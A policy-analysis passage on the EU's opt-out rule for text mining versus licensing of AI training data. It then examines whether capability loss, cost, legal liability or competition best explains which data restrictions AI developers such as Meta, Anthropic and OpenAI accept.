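In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out rule on economic grounds against an opt-in rule, under which developers would need a licence for every work. Meta paid for the research. Biga argues that if each of millions of owners can veto the use of their text, large collections become almost impossible to assemble, even when most owners would accept a small fee. He adds that companies can move to countries with looser rules, and that copyright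 would still protect authors against infringing output.

His central estimate is that the EU's economy would gain an extra €1.2 trillion by 2035 if developers could mine text freely. An opt-out rule would preserve €942 billion of that compared with an opt-in rule that substantially slowed AI development. He calls the remaining €258 billion the price of letting creators reserve their rights.

These figures depend on how much each rule slows AI down, and the training experiments offer little help in estimating that. They found almost no loss of general capability from opt-outs, so €258 billion looks high unless most of it comes from legal uncertainty and compliance work. The argument about transaction costs is stronger, because Meta ran into that problem when it tried to license books. Meta paid for a defence of the EU's opt-out rule but refused to sign the code that explains how to follow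 it. Those positions seem slightly at odds, though a company can support a rule and object to its details.

Rights holders answer that AI companies should pay for the work they use, as they do for chips and electricity. Kupferschmid (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, argues that licensing supports innovation and counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Rights holders can also point to the deals in the table as proof that licensing is workable. Their other main complaint, according to Claims Journal, is that AI companies use their work to produce competing content. An opt-out does not fully address this complaint, because the owner has to act first and may learn of the copying only after a model is trained.

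Licensing works for large publishers with lawyers and a recognisable archive, but nobody has shown that it works for millions of small websites. This is a problem for a strict licence rule, because openly licensed collections are shortest on hobby pages and everyday writing. Collective licensing, in which one organisation grants rights and collects fees for many owners, might reduce the problem, as it does for music on the radio. The owners would still have to agree on how to divide the money, and a payment based on how much one book improves a model's benchmark score would be tiny.

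### Four explanations of what developers accept

Developers may accept a restriction because it reduces capability only slightly, costs little money, is legally dangerous to break, or also applies to their rivals.

Developers have generally accepted restrictions that reduce capability only slightly and avoided those that reduce it more. Opt-outs and biology filters barely lower general scores, and leading developers have adopted them. Training only on openly licensed text lowers small models' scores by several points, and none of the leading developers does it. Stability AI loosened its image filter within about two weeks when users complained about the results. But Meta rejected toxicity filtering for Llama 2, although a moderate filter lowers most measures by only 1% or 2%, and the developers of ESM3-open accepted much worse predictions for viral mutations. Developers probably give the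 most weight to losses their own users would notice. ESM3-open's developers may have judged that few of their users needed those predictions, while Meta wanted a model that anyone could adapt to any purpose.

Hazard filters are also cheap to run, and OpenAI could reuse them for later models. Money is a poor explanation for what Ross and Anthropic did. Ross asked to pay, but Thomson Reuters refused to sell to a competitor. Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books when it already had millions of free copies on its servers.

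Legal liability explains Anthropic's switch to purchased books much better than capability does. A scanned book and a pirated copy contain the same words, so the switch can't have been about capability, and the company's staff gave legal reasons for it. Liability does less to explain why OpenAI and others filter hazardous material from their training data, since no US law required them to. They may be protecting their reputation, or may not want to help someone build a weapon. The risk of liability also didn't stop Meta from using LibGen, even though its staff knew where the books came from. A weaker model would have been a problem at the next release, years before any possible lawsuit.

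The Meta email is the clearest evidence that competition affects which restrictions developers accept, since it cited OpenAI's and Mistral's supposed use of LibGen in a request to do the same. Moonshot also judged how much hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro could safely have by what competitors had already released. The developers of Apertus applied opt-outs more strictly than they had to, but they work at public institutions and have few customers to lose. Competition is a poor explanation for responses to the EU code, because Meta and xAI rejected its copyright chapter even though their rivals have the same copyright duties under the AI Act.

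This evidence suggests that developers decide which text to give up mainly by its effect on capability, and how to obtain the rest mainly by the legal risk. The effect of competition is harder to isolate because no rule binds every developer equally, which would be the most useful test. If American courts applied the Third Circuit's reasoning to chatbots, American developers would all face much the same legal risk, but their Chinese competitors might not. The American developers' response would show whether they can accept a burdensome restriction when only some of their rivals share it.
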